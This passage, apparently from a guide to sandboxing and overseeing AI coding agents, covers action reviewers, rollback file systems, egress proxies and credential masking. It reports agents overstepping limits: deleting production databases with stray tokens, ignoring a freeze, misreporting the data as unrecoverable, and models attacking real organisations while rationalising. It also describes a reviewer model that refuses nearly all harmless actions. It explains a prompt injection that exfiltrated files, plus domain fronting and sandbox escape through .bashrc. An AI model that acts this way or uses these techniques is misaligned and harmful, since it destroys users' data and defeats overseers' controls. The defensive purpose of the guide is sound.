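| Text patterns | 43.9% | 0% | 0.007 ms |
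| Small model (qwen3:4b) | 100% | 98.3% | 142 ms |
| The team's fixed rules | 93.9% | 0% | 0.03 ms |
| The same rules after additions | 100% | 0% | 0.03 ms |

The small model blocked every attack, but it also refused 118 of the 120 harmless actions, so it barely distinguished the two. The fixed rules did far better, though their final score of 100% is less impressive than it looks because the team added five rules for attacks the first version had missed and then reran the same attacks.

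The experiment doesn't establish how well strong reviewers perform, because it used a model with only 4 billion parameters and a prompt that simply asked for "block" or "allow". Hegelich and colleagues call this a worst case and expect a leading model to block much less harmless work.

Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, found large differences between reviewing models. They gave each model the same actions with different evidence about whether the user had permission, so a model that always refused would be wrong half the time. Qwen3.5-27B got all 160 cases right. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B wrongly approved some actions and wrongly refused others. On a harder set of 1,215 access requests, the larger model was right 99.1% of the time and the smaller one 69.4%.

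The team also found that a high block rate can come from a broken reviewer. When asked for a detailed answer in a set format, the smaller model often got the format wrong, and the harness blocked the action because it couldn't parse the answer. In one run, the harness blocked all 80 forbidden actions, 58 of them because of unreadable answers, and let only 10 of the 80 permitted actions through. After the team forced the model to use the right format, it still stopped every forbidden action and let 71 permitted ones through.

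### Judging what a command does

Even a strong reviewer can't judge `make clean && make` correctly if it doesn't know what the Makefile does. Wu and colleagues built a system called Caper that runs the command first:

1. Caper saves a snapshot of the container that the agent is working in, which has no network access.
2. It runs the command and records what happens, including changed files, attempts to connect to the network and reads of password files. The agent doesn't get the output yet.
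3. A reviewing model receives a short report of these effects, along with the user's request, the conversation so far and the command.
4. If the reviewer approves, Caper keeps the changes and gives the output to the agent. Otherwise, it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

The team tested Caper and six other systems on 682 tasks where an obvious way of doing the job would cause harm. Harm occurred in 6.7% of tasks with Caper and in 14.8% to 21.2% with the others, including auto mode. But the team ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as its classifier, so the result may not reflect the version that Anthropic's customers use.

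The difference was larger when the team hid the harm inside a program that the command started. Caper let harm through in 7.8% of these tasks, while the other systems let it through in 35.3% to 94.1%. Each task also had a harmless version with the same request and command. Caper blocked 1.0% of the harmless versions, whereas reviewers that relied on text tended to block both the harmful and harmless versions.

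Caper would work well for the bookshop's clean-up script, because the reviewer would see which files the script deletes before the deletion became final. It wouldn't work for a command that changes the live customer database. The command couldn't reach the database with the network off, and if the network were on, restoring the container wouldn't undo the change.

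## Holding changes for review and undoing them

A sandbox doesn't protect the files that an agent may change, so the bookshop's agent could still delete the wrong folder in the workspace. Caper can reverse a single command if its reviewer objects. Other systems do this for a whole session. The agent works freely, but the original files stay on disk until someone accepts the changes.

### Undo features in current products

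Claude Code saves a checkpoint each time the user sends a prompt, and the `/rewind` command restores files to a checkpoint. Anthropic warns that this covers only edits made with Claude Code's own file-editing tools, so rewinding won't bring back a file that a shell command deleted. Rewinding also skips symlinks and usually misses edits by subagents, which are helper agents that the main agent starts. By default, Claude Code deletes a session's saved copies of files about 30 days after it last saved one.

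Gemini CLI saves more, copying the whole project into a separate "shadow" Git repository before one of its file tools makes a change, according to Google's *Checkpointing*. But users have to turn this on, and shell commands don't appear to trigger a copy. Nous Research's *Checkpoints and /rollback* says a similar feature in its Hermes Agent is now off by default because most users never went back to a snapshot and the snapshots took up a lot of space over time.

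### Why Git isn't enough

Many programmers would use Git to recover from an agent's mistake. Git can restore any version of a file that someone has committed, but this leaves several gaps at the bookshop:

- If the owner spent the morning rewriting the checkout page without committing it, Git may have only yesterday's version.
- Git doesn't save files it has been told to ignore. These often include password files and large files, such as photos of book covers.
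- Git doesn't cover files outside the repository, such as those in the owner's Documents folder.
- A command that deletes the whole project can delete its Git history too, unless the sandbox protects all of `.git`, as Codex's does. A copy on another server would survive.

Zhong and colleagues considered extending Git to every file an agent can reach, but this would be slow. Git has to scan all the folders to find changes, and it stores a separate copy of each changed file.

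### One mistaken deletion, step by step

Copy-on-write preserves original files without copying everything in advance. The system copies a file only when a program first tries to change it, and the program then changes the copy. The Linux file system OverlayFS works this way. *Overlay Filesystem* (Brown) describes a lower layer with the original files and an upper layer with the changes. Programs get a merged view of the two.

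Suppose the owner asks the agent to remove old build files. The shop's folder also contains `covers`, a folder of 600 photos that Git ignores. With a staging area, which holds the agent's changes until someone accepts or discards them, the deletion and its reversal could go like this:

1. The staging software makes the shop's real folder the lower layer and an empty folder the upper layer.
2. The agent runs a clean-up script, which first changes a line in a settings file. OverlayFS copies the file to the upper layer, and the script changes that copy.
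3. The script then deletes `covers` by mistake. OverlayFS leaves the photos on the disk and adds a marker called a whiteout to the upper layer, which hides them. The agent's programs can no longer find the folder.
4. When the script finishes, the software takes a snapshot, a record of the staged changes at that moment. It reports that the script changed one file and deleted one folder.
5. The agent realises that the photos weren't build files and goes back to the snapshot from before the script. The whiteout is no longer part of the current view, so the photos reappear.
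6. The agent deletes the right files. The owner reviews the changes and commits them, and the software applies them to the real folder.

The commit in step 6 makes the staged changes permanent. Unlike a Git commit, it does not add a version to the project's history, so a deletion that the owner overlooks at this stage is as final as any other deletion.

### How YoloFS works

OverlayFS handles the layers, but it needs other software to manage snapshots and reviews. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS to handle all three. It consists of a Linux file system that sits on top of the computer's existing one and a command-line program for the agent and the user. Claude Code, Copilot and Gemini CLI can send their commands through it, and each command can then access files only through YoloFS.

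When a command first changes a file, YoloFS puts a copy in a separate store. It keeps a map in memory of which paths lead to these copies, which lead to originals and which no longer exist. If a program renames a file, YoloFS only updates the map, whereas OverlayFS normally copies the file's full contents.

YoloFS also records each change in a journal. By default, it takes a snapshot after every command by adding a marker to the journal, and later edits go into new copies. To return to a snapshot, the command-line program uses the journal to rebuild the map as it was at that point. YoloFS also keeps the abandoned changes, so the agent can return to them if going back was a mistake.

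Undoing a command doesn't help if it has already read a secret, so YoloFS can also ask for permission before a file is opened. For each path, users can allow all access, allow only reads, block all access, or have YoloFS ask before any access or only before writes. A rule for a folder covers everything inside it unless a more specific rule applies. If a command tries to open a file that requires permission, YoloFS pauses the command and shows the user the path and the type of access. The user can save the answer as a rule. If nobody answers in time, YoloFS refuses access. The agent can't answer these questions, change the rules or commit its own changes.

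In the team's tests, commands needed no permission to use files inside the project. The bookshop's owner would therefore need to add a rule for the database password, which is in the same folder as the software.

Staging should also help protect the harness's settings. If a command adds a hook to `.claude/settings.json`, the change goes into the staging area. A harness running outside YoloFS would keep using the original file until the user commits the change.

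### Tests with hidden damage

Zhong and colleagues designed 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command also does damage. In one, a program that should only check code for errors deletes source files. The damaging code was in a readable script in some tasks and hidden behind several scripts or in a compiled program in others. The team ran Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6. YoloFS listed the changed files after each command, but the team didn't prompt the agent to look for damage.

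The agent noticed the damage and undid it in 8 of the 11 tasks. When a packaging command deleted the source code, README and licence, for example, the agent immediately restored the previous snapshot and then traced the deletion through three levels of scripts.

In the other 3 tasks, the agent accepted the damage because it seemed to fit the job:

- A deployment script copied the source folder to a new location and deleted the original. The agent noticed the deletion but thought it was a normal part of deployment.
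- An installation script replaced two settings files with default values. The agent read them and decided they looked safe.
- A program for fixing settings reset two files, and the agent took the changes for the fixes it had asked for.

The original files survived in all three cases because the changes were only staged. A user could have rejected them, but the experiment didn't test whether users would. The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so the lists of changes were short. After a long session, the bookshop's owner might skim a list of 300 changed files as carelessly as they might a permission prompt.

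Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 tasks and stopped to ask the user in the other. Codex asked for permission in all 11, but its prompts showed the command and not what the command would delete.

### Routine tasks and speed

The team also gave the agents 112 routine tasks, each requiring one operation, such as copying a file or searching a folder. Some of the tasks involved files outside the project.

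| Agent | Tasks completed | Times it needed the user, per task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini CLI | 75% | 2.2 |

YoloFS more than halved Claude Code's interruptions, though Codex did equally well without it. A program stood in for the user and approved every request, choosing "don't ask again" where it could, so the results don't show whether people would refuse dangerous requests. The agents also had instructions to use shell commands, and longer jobs might give different results.

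On a 16-core server, YoloFS read and wrote a 1 GB staged file within about 2% of the speed of Linux's ordinary Ext4 file system. OverlayFS was up to 23% slower than Ext4. The test excluded the initial copy, which would take noticeable time for a very large file.

In a more realistic test, the team repeatedly edited and built the Linux kernel. YoloFS took about as long as Ext4, plus 3.5 seconds at the end to commit more than 100,000 files. OverlayFS took 18% longer than YoloFS. In a separate test, OverlayFS failed after about 50 snapshots, while YoloFS handled hundreds.

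### Copying everything or only the changes

A simpler system can copy the whole workspace before each risky command and restore the copy if the command fails. Yan (2025) built a prototype that does this in *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents*. It runs commands on a safe list without making a copy and blocks commands on a list of destructive ones.

Yan timed the installation of a Python package in a workspace of about 250 MB. It took 4.69 seconds without the prototype and 6.51 seconds with it, and most of the difference came from copying the workspace. Yan reports an overhead of 14.5%, but the extra 1.82 seconds is about 39% of the original time. A larger workspace would take longer to copy.

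The prototype restored the files in all 20 tests where a command failed. However, it detects failures by checking for an error code. The bookshop's clean-up script would delete the photos and finish without an error, so the prototype would keep the deletion and discard the copy.

In *DeltaBox*, Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) built a much faster system that saves only what has changed since the last checkpoint. It restores the memory of running programs as well as files. If it restored only files, a program that keeps running between commands could still be using file contents that the rollback removed.

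DeltaBox adds a new file layer at each checkpoint and keeps a paused copy of the agent's process. The team tested it by replaying searches for solutions to real software problems from SWE-bench, in a small virtual machine with 8 GB of memory:

- Saving a checkpoint took 10.83 milliseconds on average. This happened while the agent was waiting for the model, so it caused no delay.
- Going back took 1.86 milliseconds, or 9.29 if the paused copy was no longer in memory.
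- E2B, a sandbox system that saves whole virtual machines, took 1,072 milliseconds to save and 425 to go back.

DeltaBox is most useful for software that tries many solutions and backtracks constantly. It cut the time spent saving and restoring to 1% to 2% of the total, compared with more than 40% for E2B. The bookshop's owner, who might restore an earlier version once a week, wouldn't notice the difference. A readable list of changes would probably help the owner more, but Zhong and colleagues point out that DeltaBox doesn't provide one. DeltaBox also leaves files outside the project as they are.

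### When undoing destroys newer work

Undoing an agent's mistake can also erase good work done since. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) tested three ways of undoing an agent's edit to a text file after someone else had also edited the file. Restoring the saved copy of the whole file erased the later work in all eight tests.

A more cautious method restored a file only if nobody had changed it since the agent's edit. This preserved the later work every time but left the agent's mistake in place. The third method was meant to remove only the agent's edit. It succeeded in all four tests where the edits were in different paragraphs, and it stopped without changing anything in the four where they were on the same line. The test files were small, and no two edits happened at the same time.

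Waghmare and Sufi also found that when a Git commit completed a merge, which combines two lines of work, a standard way to undo the commit restored the files but not Git's record that a merge was in progress.

Staging can cause a similar conflict. If the owner edits `checkout.py` in the real folder while the agent has a staged version, committing the agent's version could overwrite the owner's edits. Zhong and colleagues leave conflicts between sessions to other tools.

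### What file rollback can't reverse

Waghmare and Sufi give three conditions for fully undoing an action. A complete record of the earlier state must exist, the person or agent undoing the action must be able to restore that state without help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. Emailing out a customer list fails the third condition, and so does leaking a password, even if the owner replaces it.

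File rollback also can't reverse changes on other computers, such as deletions from a live database. Dong and colleagues say undoing them requires cooperation from the outside service.

Sometimes a second action can make up for the first, as when the shop refunds a customer it charged by mistake or cancels an order with a supplier. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) calls this compensation. It proposes deciding in advance which actions have a full remedy, a partial one or none, and requiring explicit authorisation for those with none, such as sending an email. Few systems offer even basic rollback. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information between sessions, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

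Returning an agent to an earlier checkpoint can cause it to repeat an outside action, because the restored agent has no memory of it. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ACRFence* with Claude Code, the Qwen3-32B model and a simulated bank. In all 10 trials, the agent made a payment, went back to a checkpoint from before the payment, and paid again. The bank checked reference numbers to reject duplicates, but the agent had generated a new number for the second payment. Zheng and colleagues propose logging such actions outside the state that gets restored and checking the log before the agent repeats one, but they haven't built this yet.

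## Controlling network access and credentials

If an agent sends a customer list to someone, restoring files can't undo the leak. To prevent leaks, the bookshop's owner can limit where the agent's commands can connect, which security engineers call egress control. The owner can also keep credentials, such as passwords, keys and tokens, where those commands can't read them.

### Why file and network limits need each other

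A command can use a gap in the file limits to get around the network limits, or the reverse. For example, Claude Code has a setting that removes the file limits and keeps the network limits. With it on, a command can't contact an unlisted website, but it can add a line to `.bashrc`. The next time the owner opens a terminal, the shell runs that line outside the sandbox, with full network access.

Small exceptions, such as making a folder of everyday programs writable so that an installer works, can cause the same problem. Anthropic therefore advises users who relax one kind of limit to check that they haven't undone the other.

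### One request through the proxy

An egress proxy is a program that makes network connections for other programs and blocks any connection its rules don't allow. Claude Code runs one on the user's computer, outside the sandbox.

Suppose a customer asks where a parcel is. The agent runs `curl`, a common program for sending web requests, to ask the courier's service at `api.courier.example`. The owner has put that address on the allowlist, the list of permitted sites. On Linux, the request goes like this:

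1. Bubblewrap starts `curl` with a private view of the network that has no connection to the outside. The only way out is a relay to the proxy.
2. Claude Code has set variables that tell programs where to find the proxy. `curl` reads them and asks the proxy to connect to `api.courier.example`.
3. The proxy compares that name with the allowlist. If the name weren't there, the request would normally wait for the user or a reviewing model to decide.
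4. The proxy looks up the numerical address that belongs to the name. It refuses to connect if the name leads only to local addresses, such as the laptop itself.
5. The proxy connects to the courier and passes encrypted data in both directions.

Step 4 matters because whoever controls a website's name can choose which address it leads to. An attacker could point an allowed name at a private service on the laptop, or at 169.254.169.254, where many cloud computers provide information about themselves, sometimes including credentials. Until version 2.1.284, Claude Code's proxy connected to whatever address an allowed name led to. The proxy still allows names that lead to other computers on an office network.

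Codex's proxy also blocks office-network addresses and names it can't look up. However, an attacker might change the address a name points to between the check and the connection, which is called DNS rebinding. OpenAI says its check makes this harder but can't rule it out, and it recommends an additional control at a lower level of the network for anyone who expects such attacks.

Both products also have settings that bypass these checks. Codex's commands have no network access by default, but a user who turns it on gets unrestricted access unless they also turn on the proxy. In Claude Code, the mode that skips permission prompts allows unlisted sites unless the user has made the allowlist strict.

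### What a hostname check can't see

When `curl` connects to `api.courier.example`, the proxy can read the hostname but not the encrypted request, so it can't distinguish checking on a parcel from uploading the customer list.

The proxy also relies on the program to name the real destination. Some hosting companies serve many websites from the same addresses. A program can give the proxy the name of an allowed site and put a different site's name inside the encrypted request. If the hosting company routes the request by the inner name, the data reaches a site that isn't on the list. Anthropic acknowledges that this technique, called domain fronting, could work against Claude Code's default proxy.

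A proxy can read the request if it decrypts the traffic and encrypts it again before sending it on. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* explains that programs in the sandbox must then trust a certificate that belongs to the proxy. Otherwise they would treat the decryption as an attack. Decryption helps only if the proxy acts on the contents. Claude Code has an experimental setting for decryption, which it uses to insert credentials but not to filter what commands send.

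Many database clients, including the bookshop's, can't use such a proxy because they ignore the variables from step 2 and try to connect directly. Plain `ssh`, used for logging in to other computers, has the same problem, and so does Node.js's built-in web-request function by default. Moving the bookshop's database onto the laptop wouldn't help on Linux, because a sandboxed command can't connect directly to services outside its sandbox.

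Docker Sandboxes, which run agents in isolated environments, avoid this problem by sending all ordinary TCP connections through a proxy on the user's computer. Most databases use TCP. According to Docker's *Local policy*, a rule can name a host and a port, so the owner could allow connections to the database and nothing else on that machine. The rule would still permit any query, including one that deletes every order.

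### How files left through an approved address

An allowlist can work exactly as designed and still let data out. Claude Cowork's proxy allowed traffic to `api.anthropic.com`, because Cowork can't work without Anthropic's models. Willison (2026), in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, credits the security company PromptArmor with finding a way to exploit this:

1. The attacker gets a file with hidden instructions into a folder that the user has shared with Cowork. The file also contains a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account.
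2. Claude reads the file and follows the instructions.
3. It opens other files in the folder and uploads them to Anthropic's file storage service, using the attacker's key.
4. The proxy sees an approved address and lets the upload through.
5. The attacker downloads the files from their own account.

Anthropic now suggests treating each allowlist entry as permission to use everything the site offers. It had thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations, but allowing `api.anthropic.com` meant allowing uploads to any Anthropic account, not just the user's.

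To fix this, Anthropic added a proxy that decrypts traffic to its own service. The proxy accepts only requests that carry the token issued to that Cowork session, so it rejects an upload that uses someone else's key. It also blocks request headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch data from elsewhere. The proxy runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't tell Cowork's requests apart from those sent by any other customer's program. An agent that gained full control of the virtual machine might therefore be able to get around the proxy.

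The same problem affects any site where strangers can open accounts. If the bookshop's owner allows `github.com` so that the agent can download software, a command could also upload the customer list to an attacker's GitHub project. When its staff use Codex, OpenAI blocks the text-sharing site `pastebin.com`, automatically allows every subdomain of `openai.com`, and requires approval for unfamiliar sites. By Anthropic's reasoning, the rule for `openai.com` would also permit uploads to a stranger's OpenAI account, unless another control checks whose key the request uses.

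Docker offers narrower rules for web traffic, which can match the type of request and the path as well as the site. The bookshop could allow requests that read a parcel's status and block those that change a delivery. But these rules can't distinguish between two accounts that use the same function. If Cowork itself needed to upload files, a path rule would have let the attacker's upload through too, and only a check on the account or token would have caught it.

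### Keeping credentials away from commands

An agent that can read a folder can often read the credentials stored in it. Anthropic lists common places to check before sharing a folder, including `.env` files, saved Git passwords and the settings folders of cloud services. Claude Code doesn't block any of these automatically, so the owner has to name each file or variable to block.

Developers have four main ways to protect a credential that the agent's work requires.

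Developers can keep a credential outside the sandbox and have another program use it. For example, a bookshop could run a small service that holds its courier's token, accepts an order number and returns a delivery status. The agent could then check on parcels but couldn't read the token or redirect a delivery. Docker does something similar with `ssh` keys. According to Docker's *Manage credentials*, a command in the sandbox can have a program on the user's computer sign something with the key but can't copy the key.

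Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains why the company adopted this approach for its hosted agent service. At first, credentials were in the same container as the code that Claude wrote, so an attacker only needed a prompt injection that got Claude to read its own environment. With those credentials, the attacker could have started new sessions without the original limits. Anthropic moved the credentials for outside tools to a separate vault. When Claude calls a tool, a proxy uses a token for that session to find the right credential and makes the call itself.

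Another option is to remove the credential before the agent starts. In the cloud version of Codex, a setup stage can use secrets and the network to install software. Codex then deletes the secrets and starts the agent, which is offline by default. This works well for a password that the shop needs only to download a private software package, but not for the courier's token, which the agent needs throughout the day.

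If a command needs access to a real credential, the developer can limit what the credential permits and how long it lasts. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* describes a key that agent-written code can read but that only lets a computer connect to OpenAI as a place to run commands. Cowork's session token has fewer rights than the user's login, and Anthropic can revoke it without affecting that login.

The scope of an API key affects how much damage its theft can do. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that outside attackers stole one of its API keys in March 2026. The key gave access to publicly available models, and the attackers used a substantial amount of credit. METR believes they didn't reach any sensitive information. A spending limit or an earlier expiry date might have reduced the loss.

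Anthropic doesn't consider narrowly scoped credentials sufficient on their own. A developer who gives an agent a limited token is guessing what the agent can't do with it, and that guess may be wrong for a more capable model.

The fourth method, masking, gives the command a placeholder that a proxy replaces with the real credential. Claude Code, Docker and OpenClaw offer versions of this, and OpenAI's *Shell* describes another for commands that run in OpenAI's containers.

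### A masked token at the bookshop

Suppose the courier's token is in a variable named `COURIER_TOKEN`. In Claude Code's user settings, the owner masks that variable, names `api.courier.example` as the only site that may receive the real value, and turns on decryption in the proxy. The site must also be on the ordinary allowlist. The next request then goes like this:

1. Claude Code starts the command with a random placeholder in `COURIER_TOKEN`. The placeholder lasts for one session.
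2. The agent's `curl` command puts the placeholder in its request, where the token would normally go.
3. The proxy checks the site as before, then decrypts the request and finds the placeholder.
4. Because the request is going to `api.courier.example`, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real token, encrypts the request again and sends it.
5. The courier accepts the token and returns the parcel's status.

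Suppose the agent follows an instruction in a malicious delivery note to send the token to an attacker's GitHub project. If `github.com` is on the allowlist, the request goes through, but the attacker receives only the placeholder. The agent could still misuse the real token by following an instruction to redirect every parcel, because the proxy would add the token to that request to the courier. The owner should therefore ask the courier for a token that can only read delivery statuses.

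Some mistakes in this setup are harmless. If the owner forgets to turn on decryption, the courier receives the placeholder and rejects it. Others expose the token:

- If the owner doesn't say which sites may receive the token, Claude Code's proxy inserts it in requests to every site on the allowlist. OpenClaw has the safer default of never inserting a credential that has no approved site.
- Claude Code can also mask part of a file by searching for a pattern. If the pattern finds nothing, the default on Linux is to let commands read the real file.
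- Masking applies only to sandboxed commands, so it doesn't stop the agent's own file-reading tool from opening a text file that contains the token.

Claude Code ignores masking rules in a project's settings, so a downloaded shop template can't direct the owner's token to a stranger's site.

Masking can also fail if the approved site repeats the token in its reply. OpenAI's example sends a token to a test website that returns the headers it receives. OpenAI says the model never sees real values, so its system presumably removes them from replies, but other proxies may not.

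This method wouldn't protect the bookshop's database password, because most database clients don't use the proxy. A better solution would be a service outside the sandbox that holds the password and runs a few approved queries.

### When the user delivers the attack

In Anthropic's February 2026 exercise, a pasted prompt led Claude to send out cloud credentials in 24 of 25 attempts. The attacker only needed to send an email along the lines of "can you run this for me?" and did not have to hide instructions in a web page or a file.

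The result shows that a user may not want everything in a request they send. Anthropic says a human contractor given the same prompt would have done the same thing. All 25 attempts used that prompt, so the result doesn't indicate how often Claude would fall for other prompts, or how often employees would fall for such an email.

Limits outside the model don't depend on what the user meant. Either a block on reading the credentials file or a strict allowlist would have stopped the theft, but only if someone had set it up beforehand. Claude Code's default settings let commands read that file.

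The prompt also nearly spread by accident. When the researchers posted it in Anthropic's internal chat, someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read those messages. The researchers added a unique marker to the conversation so they would notice if an agent read the prompt.

### Tests that were supposed to be offline

A network limit is useful only if it works. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests that were meant to be offline. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, added a fourth incident. The incidents involved seven test runs in total.

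In each test, the model's task was to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of text. According to the prompts, the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that built the tests, knew about the mistake.

| Model | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally made its target unreachable, tried eight times to end the task, then broke into an outsider's computer |
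| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, it attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed, and used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database |
| Internal research model | It scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it realised the target was real |

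The details of the Opus 4.6 case come from SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*.

In its July report, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, partly because the models had said they were in a simulation. In its September report, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. In reruns of the Mythos 5 case, making it clearer that the systems were real didn't meaningfully change what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

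The models' behaviour was a serious problem in itself, but Anthropic also believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. The false statement in the prompt may have made matters worse, since a model that believes it is offline has reason to think any website it reaches is fake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) now recommends an instruction ("You should not access the internet") instead of a claim ("You do not have internet access").

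The incidents went unnoticed for months. The earliest was in January 2026, and Anthropic started looking only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the time of its first report hadn't detected anything. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 runs but missed the January incident, so it later searched about 481 million transcripts, 9.2 million of which needed a closer look. Trying to open an outside website before each test would have been far easier than searching the transcripts afterwards.

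Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said many security specialists would see the July incidents as sloppy (Gallagher, Manson and Robertson, *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*). He said security firms often test dangerous software, and others expect them to make sure their sandboxes work.

### Checking the isolation before a run

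Sandbox software can fail to apply its network settings, so reading them isn't enough to confirm that access is restricted. GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* describes a flaw in Anthropic's sandbox software. An empty allowlist should have blocked every site, but the software didn't properly enforce the network limits. Anthropic fixed this in version 0.0.16. Amazon's engineers found a similar flaw in Sandman, where containers labelled as offline could reach the internet.

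Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify the isolation before every cybersecurity evaluation. The sandbox should be able to connect only to the model, and the keys for that connection should stay outside the sandbox. Before a series of runs, testers should also have the model look for flaws in the configuration and then try to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. They should supervise this test closely and run it without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. Testers should also confirm that the task is possible, because agents that can't reach their target often look for another way to finish.

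The bookshop needs only a few minutes of testing. The owner should ask the agent to run the commands, because commands that the owner types into Claude Code usually run outside the sandbox. With the setup described above, the results should be:

| Test from inside the sandbox | Expected result |
| --- | --- |
| Contact the courier's service | It answers |
| Contact an unlisted website | The proxy refuses or asks for approval |
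| Contact the same website without using the proxy | The connection fails |
| Display `COURIER_TOKEN` | A placeholder appears |
| Open a password file that the owner has blocked | The operating system refuses |

The third test is easy to forget. If the proxy refuses a website but a direct connection succeeds, the allowlist restricts only programs that use the proxy. The owner should repeat the tests after updating Claude Code or changing its settings, and should decline any offer to retry a failed command outside the sandbox, since the retry would succeed only because the sandbox's restrictions didn't apply.

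## Protecting customer records from deletion and disclosure

A network proxy can't protect a database from an agent that has permission to connect to it. Once the bookshop's agent is connected, the damage it can do depends on the rights of its database account. Whoever controls the hosting account can also destroy customer records without touching the database software, by deleting the disk that stores them. In April 2026, an agent deleted a small software company's data this way.

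### How PocketOS lost its database

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and customer records. It kept its live database with Railway, a cloud hosting company. On April 24, an agent in the Cursor code editor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted it. The company's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, describes this sequence:

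1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a test version of the software, when it ran into a problem with a login.
2. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, which is a disk that Railway provides over the network. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It looked for a token that would let it do this and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains.
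4. It sent Railway a single request to delete the volume. Railway accepted the token and deleted the volume immediately, without asking for confirmation. The volume held the live database.
5. The backups that Railway kept for that volume disappeared too.

Crane says the deletion took nine seconds. When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This explanation fits the events, but it is weak evidence of why the agent acted because, as Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out, a model produces such a confession from patterns in its training data and the conversation so far.

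Railway's account comes from Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. It agrees that the agent found a token on the user's machine and that one request deleted the volume with no way to undo it. The two accounts differ on other points:

| | PocketOS's founder | Railway |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The token | Every token has full access, and Railway offers no narrower kind | Narrower kinds exist, but the steps for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious |
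| The backups | Railway stored them in the same volume, so the deletion erased them | The deletion made them look unavailable, and Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site |
| The data | The newest usable backup was three months old | Railway recovered all of it |

The last row is mostly a matter of timing. Crane wrote the post about 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway still couldn't say whether recovery was possible. By April 27, Crane had confirmed that Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Meanwhile, PocketOS had restored the old backup and was helping customers rebuild three months of bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. A Railway spokesperson told Chandler that much of the delay arose because a support engineer thought someone was already handling the request (*AI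 Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, 2026).

Apart from a type for third-party apps, the tokens that Abdelwahab lists differ in where they work (a whole account, a workspace, a project or one environment within a project) but not in what they allow there. Even if Crane had picked the narrowest kind of token to manage the live site's domains, it might still have been able to delete the live site's volume.

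Railway's dashboard already held deleted volumes for 48 hours before erasing them, but the older route that the agent used did not. Railway has since added the delay to that route and now also delays deleting backups.

### Replit and DataTalks.Club

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an app with an agent from the coding platform Replit. The agent deleted a database with records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies, although Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes and, according to SaaStr, had repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters. The agent then said the data could not be recovered, but Lemkin restored it. According to heise's *Artificial intelligence*, Lemkin described the app as a demo, although it contained real data.

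Replit used the same database for testing and the live app, so the agent could damage live records during ordinary development. It now gives each published app a separate live database and connects the agent's sessions to a development database.

The third case involved DataTalks.Club, which runs free data courses. Grigorev explains in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* that the site used Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure. Terraform keeps a state file that lists everything it manages. On February 26, 2026, Grigorev was working on a new laptop without that file, so Terraform had no record of the existing infrastructure and started creating duplicates.

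Grigorev asked Claude Code to remove the duplicates, and also copied over an archive containing the old state file. The agent unpacked the archive, which replaced the current state file with the old one. It then ran `terraform destroy`, which deletes everything listed in the state file. That included the live database, with two and a half years of students' work, and its automatic snapshots. Amazon's support team found a snapshot that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

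| Case | What made the deletion possible | Control that would have stopped it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PocketOS | A powerful hosting token in a file the agent could read | Keeping the token where the agent couldn't read it |
| Replit | One database for testing and live use | A separate test database |
| DataTalks.Club | An agent with the right to destroy live infrastructure | Deletion protection that the agent couldn't remove, or a separate cloud account |

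No attacker was involved in any of these cases, and written instructions failed in at least two of them. Crane's project rules and Lemkin's instructions in capital letters both prohibited this kind of action. Warnings from tools aren't much more effective. Prisma, which makes database software, notes that a tool's error message often includes the option that skips the warning, such as `--force`, and an agent trying to finish its task will use it. In one case Prisma cites, a request to add a single field ended with 87 deleted tables because the project's settings pointed at the live database.

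### Separate accounts for the bookshop

The bookshop's owner currently uses one database password for everything. Assuming the shop uses PostgreSQL, a common database system, the owner could replace it with several accounts, or roles, each with fewer rights:

1. Test and live data go into separate databases with different passwords. The agent that changes the shop's software gets only the test password, and the owner moves the live password out of the shop's folder.
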